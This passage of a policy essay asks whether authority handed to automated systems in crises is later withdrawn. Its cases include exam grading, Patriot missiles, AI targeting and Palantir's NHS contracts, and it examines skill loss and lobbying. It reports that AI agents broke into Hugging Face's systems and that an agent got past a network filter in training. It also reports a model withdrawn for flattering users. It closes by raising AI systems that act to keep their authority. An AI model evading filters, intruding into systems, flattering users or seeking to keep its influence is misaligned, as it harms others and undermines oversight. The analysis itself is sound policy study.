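Dropping the model also caused problems. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points in a year, which made the results harder to compare with those of other years. Critics had also complained that the model favoured fee-paying independent schools, because it relied more on teachers' grades in small classes. By one measure, dropping it made this inequality worse. Under the model, the share of grades at A or above rose by 5.2 points more at independent schools than at sixth-form colleges (5.4 against 0.2). Under the final grades, it rose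 by 7.4 points more (17.1 against 9.7).

In a written statement to Parliament's education committee, Ofqual (2020) argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students wanted a chance to affect their own grades. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in the laboratory. But the students were also choosing between a lower grade from the model and a higher one from their teachers. A year in which teachers had graded more harshly than the model would be a better test of whether students objected to the algorithm itself.

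The rollback was nearly complete. The model's grade stood in 15,939 A-level results, all where it was higher than the teacher's. Williamson cancelled exams again the next winter and promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms" (Whittaker, 2021, *Teacher assessment grades to replace GCSE and A-level exams in 2021*). The Office for Statistics Regulation warned in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) that public bodies might now avoid statistical models even where the models would help. If it was right, the episode left such models with less authority in some fields than they would otherwise have had.

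### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode exists because a ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to react. The army had this option long before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so the war activated authority already built into the system, much as an emergency declaration activates a standing statute.

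Patriot batteries destroyed several Iraqi missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they also shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery killed the two crew of a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile aimed at its radar. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to accept that classification, and they did. On 2 April another battery killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, describes how that battery had its launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared, the crew received an order to make the launchers ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

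In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. The board also explained that even rare errors mattered because, with about 60 batteries in the region and 41,000 allied flights, the radars had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat.

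No one could hide the deaths, and the victims belonged to armed forces that could demand an inquiry. Yet the Patriot still has its automatic mode. Operators can take over decisions about aircraft, which usually allow more time, but if they had to approve every launch against a salvo of ballistic missiles, some of the missiles could get through. The army therefore had good reason to keep the automation and change how crews used it.

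### A Soviet launch system and AI targeting

In the early 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes it as semi-automatic. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the link to the military command was dead, the decision to launch would pass to a few officers in a bunker. They could fire rockets that transmitted launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet leadership reportedly considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

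Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, entered service in 1985. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, but in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that the system was still in service. It is the clearest case here of a dormant power. No known accident gave the public a reason to demand its removal, and for years few people knew it existed. But its survival is weak evidence of a ratchet, because the danger of a nuclear first strike did not end with the Cold War. Supporters also argue that it makes a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to confirm an attack.

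In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used AI software to suggest targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew that roughly one in ten identifications was wrong. The army denied that software identified militants for it and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, much of the authority over strikes passed to the software in practice, even though people formally kept it.

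A ceasefire in October 2025 greatly reduced the number of strikes, and presumably the use of such systems. Rollback would mean giving the systems a smaller role in choosing each target, and the army does not publish the figures that would show whether this has happened. The United States has meanwhile expanded its own decision-support system, Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps to identify targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its contract with the software company Palantir from $480 million to almost $1.3 billion. The increase shows that the military wanted more of the software, but does not measure how much its officers defer to it.

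### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have recently taken authority away from their own systems. After a series of incidents, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model designed to work alone on long tasks, then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026).

That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company spent two weeks without running the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got past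 a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models.

The companies had given these systems their access during ordinary work, not in an emergency. The cases show that a developer can withdraw authority quickly, because it controls the computers and a pause mostly delays its own products. A hospital or grid company that depended on the same model would have to keep its service running throughout the pause. OpenAI's decision to restore limited access shows that even a developer has reasons to return authority to a system once it believes it has fixed the problem.

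### Comparing the cases

| Case | Were errors visible? | Could those harmed apply pressure? | Was there a human alternative? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2020 | Partly, through appeals | Mostly one at a time | Yes, for flagged videos | Reviewers began returning within about six months |
| English exam grades, 2020 | Yes, all on one day | Yes, with parents and teachers | Yes, already on file | Dropped after four days |
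| Patriot, 2003 | Yes | Yes, through allied forces | For aircraft, but hardly for missiles | More oversight recommended, automatic mode kept |
| Perimeter, from 1985 | None known | No | Yes, the ordinary chain of command | Reported in service in 2011 |
| AI targeting in Gaza, from 2023 | Disputed | Very little | Yes, but slower | No public evidence of withdrawal |
| AI developers, 2026 | Yes, after investigation | Yes, including other companies | Yes, or the work could wait | Paused for weeks, with some access restored |

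The English exam model lost its authority fastest. Its errors were visible, its victims were organised and a replacement was ready, but it is unclear from this case which of these mattered most. Judging by the Patriot, visible errors and influential victims seem not to be enough to end a system's authority when people are too slow to do its job. A human alternative may also be insufficient if nothing prompts anyone to use it, as with Perimeter.

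Speed and skill, two obstacles the grid company might face, were hardly a problem in the exam case. Teachers had been assessing students all year, and six months was too short for YouTube's reviewers to forget how to do their work. Both organisations also treated the arrangement as temporary from the start. The two cases are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an agency had relied on an AI system for ten years and dismissed the people who used to do the work.

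These six cases are a small sample and, like the famous emergency laws, a biased one, because they include only systems that journalists, regulators or the companies themselves happened to document. Among civilian systems, this bias probably makes withdrawal look more common than it is, since the errors that attract an inquiry also create pressure to remove the system. If a benefits office began letting software reject claims in April 2020 and never stopped, there may be no report about it.

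## Loss of human skill as an obstacle to taking functions back

If a company withdraws authority from an AI system, somebody else has to do the work, and may no longer know how. Most emergency powers do not raise this problem. When Britain abolished its identity cards in 1952, nobody had to relearn anything. YouTube's reviewers and England's teachers could take their work back in 2020 because they still knew how to do it.

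People who stop doing a task get worse at it, though a refresher course may be enough to restore the skill. An organisation can also lose an ability, through what is called *organisational forgetting*, when the people who have it leave, their tools stop working and nobody updates the written procedures. Automation can also stop newcomers from learning, since they have no work to practise on. That loss may go unnoticed for years, until the older staff retire.

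Strikes at two American aircraft makers help to distinguish what workers forget from what an organisation forgets. Supervisors and managers took the assembly workers' places on the line during the strikes. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem*, costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and then quickly returned to their usual level. The economists who studied the figures concluded that an organisation forgets less if its managers know how to do the work, but their evidence comes from short absences after which the workers returned.

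### How quickly organisations forget

Factories usually need less labour for each unit as they gain experience. If experience fades, last month's output should help more than output from two years ago, and economists can estimate how much more. The *retention rate*, ρ, is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next:

K(t) = ρ·K(t−1) + q(t)

Here K(t) is the stock of experience at the end of month t, and q(t) is that month's output. If production stops, q is zero, and after n months a share ρⁿ of the original stock remains.

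In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated a monthly retention rate of about 0.75 for learning at the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), C. Lanier Benkard estimated a rate of about 0.96 for the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built in the 1970s and early 1980s. Lockheed cut production sharply in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each plane rose.

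| Time since production stopped | Experience left at 0.75 (shipyards) | Experience left at 0.96 (L-1011) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 18% | 78% |
| One year | 3% | 61% |
| Three years | 0.003% | 23% |

A factory loses ability more slowly than it loses experience. Suppose each doubling of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20 per cent. If a factory that shut down lost experience at Benkard's rate of 39 per cent a year, it could still build the plane, but each one would take about 17 per cent more labour after one year and about 60 per cent more after three.

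The same calculation at the shipyard rate gives 28 times as much labour after a three-year gap. A yard with no experience would have needed only a few times as much labour as a practised one, so the formula cannot hold at that rate over so long a gap.

The shipyard estimate is also in doubt. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), Thompson examined historical records from Calship, one of the largest yards, and found that much of the apparent learning coincided with more machinery and with worse ships, which were more likely to develop dangerous fractures. In *How much did the Liberty shipbuilders forget?* (2007), he used National Archives records to re-estimate forgetting. The new rates were much lower than the earlier ones and "may well be zero". Benkard's figure is therefore the safer of the two, although it comes from one aircraft at one company.

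The two rates may not apply to work that consists mainly of judgement. Building an aircraft is a repeated task, and the hours it takes are a good measure of how well the factory does it. A grid dispatcher's skill matters most in rare failures, so her company could lose the ability to handle one without any change in its daily figures. Part of a factory's experience lies in its layout, tools and suppliers, while a doctor can take much of hers to another hospital. People whose work has been automated often still monitor the system, which may preserve some of their knowledge. These differences would not all change the estimate in the same direction, so studies of automation are a better guide than an adjusted factory rate.

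### Pilots who rely on the autopilot

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers first switched off the autopilot and, in some runs, also the display that shows how to steer. The pilots mostly kept to their assigned course, speed and altitude, although only two said they ever practised with both aids off.

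The pilots did worse when they had to work out where they were and what to do next. Without the flight computer, they had to navigate by radio beacons, which none had practised recently. Only one finished the exercise without an error. Four did not set the course for the final approach, and three descended below the minimum height.

The researchers also disabled the cockpit's warning system, without telling the pilots, and introduced faults in the instruments. When one fault made every speed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but half of them set off the stall warning at least four times before they had dealt with the problem.

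Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not show that the pilots had ever been better at these tasks. An older experiment makes it more plausible that their skills had declined. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures had deteriorated significantly.

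In the 747 study, pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in errors, though with 16 pilots the estimate is rough. Following the computer closely may help pilots keep their skills for longer, or attentive pilots may simply be better navigators. Most of a grid dispatcher's work is more like navigation and diagnosis than steering, so the pilots' worse results on those tasks are the relevant ones.

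### Doctors who work with detection software

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who had got used to this software performed without it.

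Four Polish clinics introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

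The study compared two periods, so something other than the software may have changed between them. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been less dangerous ones.

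*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way and suggested seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after its removal. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

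| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after the removal. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If so, skill would come back by itself once people returned to the work.

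The Norwegian result can be read in other ways. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also didn't improve their results while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had been gaining ordinary experience for about two years, which could hide a loss.

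A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the software. On present evidence, a modest loss of skill is possible while people use the software, but a lasting loss is unproven.

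Even a temporary loss of skill would matter to an organisation deciding whether to take a task back. The obvious test is to compare the system with the organisation's own staff working unaided, but if using the system has made the staff worse, the system will look better than it would have at the start. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier trials of detection software, which found that it increased the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Zhou replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used the software before.

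### Learners who start with AI

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) reports a randomised experiment, run for the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked on tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs most to check an AI system's work. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

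Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. However, the programmers chose how to use it, so differences between the people may explain the scores. The experiment also covered only one session, and a programmer who works with the library for a year might catch up.

A study from medicine is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without detection software. Those who had trained with it did better when they later worked independently. With only six doctors, the difference could come from one or two talented trainees. The type of tool may also matter, because the detection software marks a growth and leaves the trainee to examine it, while a coding assistant can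 do the whole task.

If an emergency halts recruitment altogether, the quality of AI-assisted training makes no difference, because the grid company would have no trainees to teach by either method.

### Rebuilding a lost skill

The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the use of the sun and stars to find a ship's position, in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Restoring it took little effort, since the first students got only about three hours of teaching, and instructors and textbooks were still available because the academy that trains officers for American merchant ships had never stopped teaching it. The Navy had recovered the basic knowledge, but a few hours of lectures were not enough to make its officers proficient yet.

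Local governments in the United States often take services back from private contractors. *Beyond the Market versus Planning Dichotomy* (2007), by Amir Hefetz and Mildred Warner, matched successive national surveys of these governments and reported that between 1997 and 2002 they took back 18 per cent of services and newly contracted out 12 per cent. Managers most often gave poor quality and disappointing savings as their reasons for taking services back.

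This is good evidence that organisations often take back work they have given away. But a town that ends its contract for refuse collection can hire the contractor's drivers, because the skill is still in the labour market. If software had collected the refuse for ten years, there might be no drivers to hire. The surveys also recorded who provided each service but not what the change cost.

The United States had trouble making Fogbank, a classified material in its W76 submarine missile warheads, after almost all the experts had retired or left. A plant in Tennessee made the material until 1989. When the government decided to refurbish the warheads about ten years later, it found that it had kept few records of the process. It built a new plant, but the first batches had faults. According to an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the old process had depended on an impurity in one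 ingredient, which modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records might have left it out.

Engineers solved the problem in 2008, after the government had spent about $69 million on it and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year. The delay was tolerable because the old warheads were still in service. A grid company could not go for years with nobody in control, so it would have to leave the AI system in charge while it retrained its staff.

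### Short emergencies and repeated extensions

Six months of automation would probably not stop the grid company from taking dispatch back. At Benkard's rate of forgetting, it would still have 78 per cent of its experience. The dispatchers might be slower to diagnose a fault, since pilots' memory for procedures had weakened after four months, but they could practise in a simulator before taking over. The main danger in so short a time is that the company dismisses the dispatchers to save money, and many would have other jobs six months later.

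Suppose the company keeps its dispatchers but extends the arrangement every six months and hires nobody new. It starts with 30 dispatchers, needs 18 to cover every shift, and loses 10 per cent of those who remain each year. The number left after n years is

30 × 0.9ⁿ

Suppose a power company gives an AI control of its grid in a crisis and extends the arrangement every six months. If its staff of 30 dispatchers shrinks by a tenth each year, it will have 27 after one year, about 22 after three, and fewer than 18 after five. The loss looks small at each extension because the company never loses more than two dispatchers between one extension and the next. But by the tenth extension it can no longer cover every shift, and the remaining dispatchers have not run the grid for five years.

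Taking the work back also gets harder with each extension. After six months, staff need a few weeks of practice, but after five years the company may have to train new recruits for two years while paying for both them and the AI system. A manager who looks only at the next six months will find it cheaper to extend every time, even if she would have refused a ten-year arrangement at the start. Britain's Parliament renewed its 1974 terrorism powers in similarly short steps for a quarter of a century, but the passage of time alone did not make the police more dependent on them.

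Posner and Vermeule objected that the ratchet theory lacks a mechanism. For automated tasks, loss of skill could be that mechanism, and it can operate even if nobody vetoes or lobbies against returning the work to people. The effect is weaker where people elsewhere still do the same work. The grid company could recruit dispatchers from a neighbouring country, as the Navy could draw on teachers from the merchant marine, unless the neighbours had automated their grids in the same years.

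## Agencies, suppliers and users who want crisis programmes kept

An organisation that still has the skill to take a task back may meet opposition when it tries. Higgs's opportunists include officials and lobbyists who defend a programme after its crisis has passed. Other scholars have explained why such defenders often win, even when the programme costs the public more than it is worth.

### Why a costly programme can survive

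The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a few people with a lot at stake organise more easily than many people with little at stake. Suppose a government starts buying masks from 20 factories during an epidemic and keeps buying them afterwards. The programme costs £120 million a year, or £3 from each of 40 million taxpayers. The factories make a profit of £40 million, or £2 million each, and spend the other £80 million producing masks that are now worth only £30 million to the public. The country therefore loses £50 million a year.

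A taxpayer who campaigned against the programme could save at most £3 a year, and would save just as much if others campaigned instead. The factories could each contribute £100,000, a twentieth of their yearly profit from the masks, and together have £2 million to spend on lobbying. Legislators would therefore hear almost entirely from the factories.

Gordon Tullock described a further difficulty in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). If an owner sells her factory, the price will include the profit the buyer expects from the masks. A buyer who wants a 10 per cent return will pay an extra £20 million for an extra £2 million a year, and the seller keeps that gain. The buyer then earns only an ordinary return, but he would lose £20 million if the government ended the programme, so he has a strong reason to oppose ending it.

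The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), argued that people also build their lives around a policy. Workers who expect a state pension save less and cannot make up the difference at sixty. Such commitments take years to form, so a new programme is easier to cut. Margaret Thatcher's government reduced Britain's earnings-related state pension in 1986, eight years after it began, when few people had retired on it.

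Organised defenders sometimes lose. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) examines four American agencies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed three, including the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated air fares. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, and the article attributes its survival to the active network of groups around it. Four cases are too few to rule out other explanations, but they suggest that an agency's beneficiaries cannot save it unless they are well connected.

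### How often agencies end

Many political scientists used to believe that government agencies almost never die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, seemed to confirm this. He studied 421 agencies that existed within American government departments in 1923 or 1973 and found that only 27 had ended.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59 per cent, although the article prints 62.

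Most of the difference comes from the samples. Kaufman's method missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. If the government had created 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1970, his list would have included only the 40 survivors. Only 175 of his 421 agencies dated from 1923 or earlier, so his method could not have recorded the end of any of the others. Of those 175, 15 per cent ended within the fifty years. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the main departments, which may be less durable.

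Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and original set of functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining tasks. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. His figures are therefore strong evidence that agencies are not immortal, but they do little to refute Higgs, whose main concern is authority.

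Lewis also estimated how several factors affect an agency's risk of closure in a given year. An agency designed to be temporary was more than three times as likely to end as other agencies, after allowing for other influences. An agency created by statute was about half as likely to end as one created by executive action. The risk was about two thirds higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. A crisis agency that a president sets up by order for a limited time should therefore be fairly easy to close, especially after the other party wins the presidency.

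Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure does not simply fall as it gets older. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning how well it works. Their model also implies that when closure is expensive, governments short of money are less likely to attempt it, so a tight budget may protect a wasteful agency.

### Price controllers and airport screeners

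The Office of Price Administration, which set American prices and rationed goods in the Second World War, employed tens of thousands of people and relied on many more volunteers. Most Americans polled in early 1946 wanted to keep price controls. The National Association of Manufacturers spent about $3 million campaigning against them, and that autumn livestock producers kept animals off the market until the government lifted controls on meat prices. The agency closed in 1947.

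Olson's argument fits this outcome well, because millions of shoppers gained from the controls and organised businesses opposed them. It fits less well with the Railroad Administration, the agency that ran American railways during the First World War. The railway unions wanted the government to keep the railways, and the owners wanted them back. Both sides were organised, and Congress returned the railways to their owners in 1920.

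The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, has lasted. Congress created it in November 2001 to take over airport screening from the airlines' contractors. It employs roughly 60,000 people and buys costly scanners. Passengers pay a security fee of $5.60 for a one-way trip, which few of them notice. Airports may apply to use private screeners under the agency's supervision, but only about 20 of more than 400 do.

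The agency may survive because its benefits are concentrated in a few groups while its costs are spread across many people. But it might have lasted even if no union or scanner company had lobbied for it, because, as with the temporary security laws, terrorism has no clear end and legislators fear blame for the next attack.

### Palantir and the National Health Service

In March 2020 the National Health Service (NHS) in England needed to know quickly where it had beds, ventilators and staff. Palantir, an American software company that also supplies the Pentagon, charged £1 to help build a Covid-19 data store.

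| Date | Agreement | Value | How the supplier was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Covid-19 data store | £1 | No competition |
| December 2020 | Two more years of the data store | About £23 million | No open tender |
| November 2023 | Federated Data Platform, for up to seven years | Up to £330 million | Open tender |
| November 2026 | Extension of the platform to March 2029 | Part of the £330 million | Option in the 2023 contract |

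The Federated Data Platform links data held by hospitals so staff can schedule operations and plan discharges. It runs on Foundry, Palantir's existing data software. Doctors and managers still make the decisions, so the case is better evidence about dependence on a supplier than about authority given to a machine.

Martha Dark, a campaigner against Palantir's NHS work, sees the £1 contract as the start of a tactic. In *Palantir's UK Troubles Expose the Limits of 'Free' Tech Deals* (2026), she quotes the government's chief commercial officer, who said in 2023 that charging little or nothing to "gain a commercial foothold" went against the principles of public procurement. Officials released details of the data store contract only hours before the legal campaign group Foxglove was ready to go to court for them, according to Tech Monitor's *Palantir awarded huge contract to run NHS's Federated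 Data Platform*.

NHS England says in its *Contract explainer* that it chose the supplier of the permanent platform through an open tender, with many assessors and published criteria. That answers the charge that nobody else could bid. But by the day of the award, 26 of the trusts that run NHS hospitals had piloted a version of the platform, and Palantir had worked with NHS data for more than three years. A rival would have had to match that experience, and nobody can say whether Palantir would have won without it.

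NHS England also points to terms meant to let it leave. It committed to only three years, with options to extend by two years, then one, then one more. It can export its data at any time, it owns the data model and tools it commissioned, and its own staff run many of the national products. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, calls the arrangement "a permanent lock-in" in TechRadar's *'NHS users report that it is awful to use'*, because the NHS pays for a subscription and will have no software when it ends. If the NHS left, it would keep its data and designs but lose Foundry, and it might have to rebuild tools that depend on Foundry.

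The benefits are also disputed. NHS England notes that the government's projects authority gave the programme its top rating, green, in July 2025. According to Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform*, NHS England had also credited the platform with more operations and shorter waits, but later conceded that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. The Week's *Palantir’s controversial NHS contract* reports that 139 trusts were officially live on the platform in June 2026, but 52 of them used none of its applications.

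The first three years of Palantir's NHS contract were due to end in early 2027, and in June 2026 the House of Commons health committee recommended against an extension. But a government review found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026), citing the Financial Times. On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that the contract would run until 2029. He called the extension "a bridge, not the destination", according to Stan's *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (2026).

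The government had known the date of the break clause since 2023, so it was partly responsible for the shortage of time. While the contract was still under review, ministers confirmed that they expected every hospital trust to start using the platform's core products by 2028/29, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026). Each trust that complies will make a later change of supplier more disruptive. Critics also say ministers had more time than they claimed. *One end date is not an exit*, a post in europeanpowell's personal newsletter, reports Foxglove's view that the contract already obliges Palantir to support a handover for up to 24 months.

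The new timetable could cause the same problem again. Frith said the search for a new supplier would begin in the second half of 2027 and take 18 months. Even if it starts on 1 July 2027, it will finish in January 2029, about three months before Palantir's contract ends. The review had judged four months too short. Unless the 18 months include the handover, ministers will have to find another stopgap, and the 2023 contract has two unused one-year options.

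Palantir has worked to keep its position. Hegarty (2026), in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, writing for Foxglove, quotes an email in which the company's chief lobbyist told MPs that the extension was a "certainty" and explained how Palantir would use the time to prepare for future contracts. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, obtained documents showing that Palantir also led a review of how the Ministry of Defence buys software, and recommended in it that the ministry expand existing contracts without fresh competition. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. At about the same time, it gave Palantir a £240 million contract without competition.

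These records show that the company sought influence, but not that lobbying decided the NHS extension. If the review was right about the disruption, that was reason enough to extend. The opponents were also better organised than Olson's taxpayers, since they included doctors' groups, campaigners and two parliamentary committees. They won an end date and a promise of new competition, though Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid.

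Britain's housing ministry, by contrast, removed Palantir from a crisis programme. In 2022 the company supplied free software to help house refugees from Ukraine. Dark reports that the price rose to more than £10 million within two years, and that the ministry then replaced the software with its own system, which it says has saved millions. The task was narrower than running a data platform for the whole hospital system, and the software probably had fewer users who would notice the change.

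Britain's electricity system operator, which resembles the imaginary grid company, chose to keep Palantir as a supplier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir gets £21m from Britain's grid, no competition*, reports that it renewed the contract for £21.2 million without inviting other bids, and that its legal justification amounted to a description of how hard it would be to switch. The contract is for data software, and there is no sign that Palantir's system dispatches power, so an operator can evidently come to depend on a supplier long before it hands over control of the grid.

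### Maven becomes a permanent programme

The Pentagon's Maven system is a weaker example of a crisis programme because it began in 2017 as an effort to label drone footage, not as a response to an emergency. Google, the first main contractor, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir built the later system. Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

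On 9 March 2026, during American strikes on Iran, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Palantir's Maven AI system a *program of record* by the end of September. According to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware), such a programme has its own protected line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. Congress must still approve the money each year, but officials no longer have to find it in experimental funds. The war may have hastened the decision, although the system had been growing for years.

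Some of Palantir's lobbying for Maven is on the public record. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, states that the company's chief technology officer told a House committee in 2024 that the system had tens of thousands of users and urged Congress to fund it further. The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling in 2025. This does not prove that his testimony had any effect, since the Pentagon's own officials wanted more of the software.

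Those officials may now be the stronger constituency. In September 2026 a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 people were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). With Maven, about 20 people in one army corps reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq War. If that is accurate, a commander who gave up the software would need about a hundred times as many staff or have to accept far fewer targets.

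The Pentagon has been more willing to exclude one of Maven's suppliers than to give up Maven itself. The system used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards, and it later made Maven permanent.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

People can also defend a system without owning it, selling it or working for it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT and quickly restored it after some users complained that its replacement, GPT-5, was colder. Others had built working routines around GPT-4o or had come to treat it as a companion. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had been a mistake to withdraw models so suddenly when people depended on them.

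The reprieve lasted six months. At the end of January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and did so despite further protests. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. It had also given two weeks' notice and let people adjust the tone of its newer models. The remaining users cared a great deal but were too few to change a commercial decision.

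Their attachment was evidence that a familiar system can be hard to remove even when the supplier has a more capable replacement, but not that the old model served them better. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much, and some of the warmth that users later missed may have come from the same tendency.

The protests are a poor guide to how people would react to AI with public authority, because GPT-4o made no binding decisions about other people. Its users chose it for themselves and could stop at any time. If a benefits office used AI to reject claims, the officials who saved time would be its users, while the claimants would bear its mistakes. The officials might want to keep the system for the same reasons people wanted to keep GPT-4o. The claimants might want it gone, but ministers would consult the officials about whether it worked.

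## AI systems that act to keep the authority they were given

Officials, suppliers and users defended the crisis programmes described so far. A price control or a data contract cannot argue for its own renewal, but an AI system that plans ahead, writes reports and operates other software might influence the decision to remove it. Emergency law has no close parallel to this. Officials do argue for keeping their own powers, but legislators have long experience with officials and can usually guess their motives.

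An *influence-seeking AI system* is one whose behaviour tends to gain or keep influence over decisions, whether or not anyone intended it. Such a system need not have feelings or any wish to survive.

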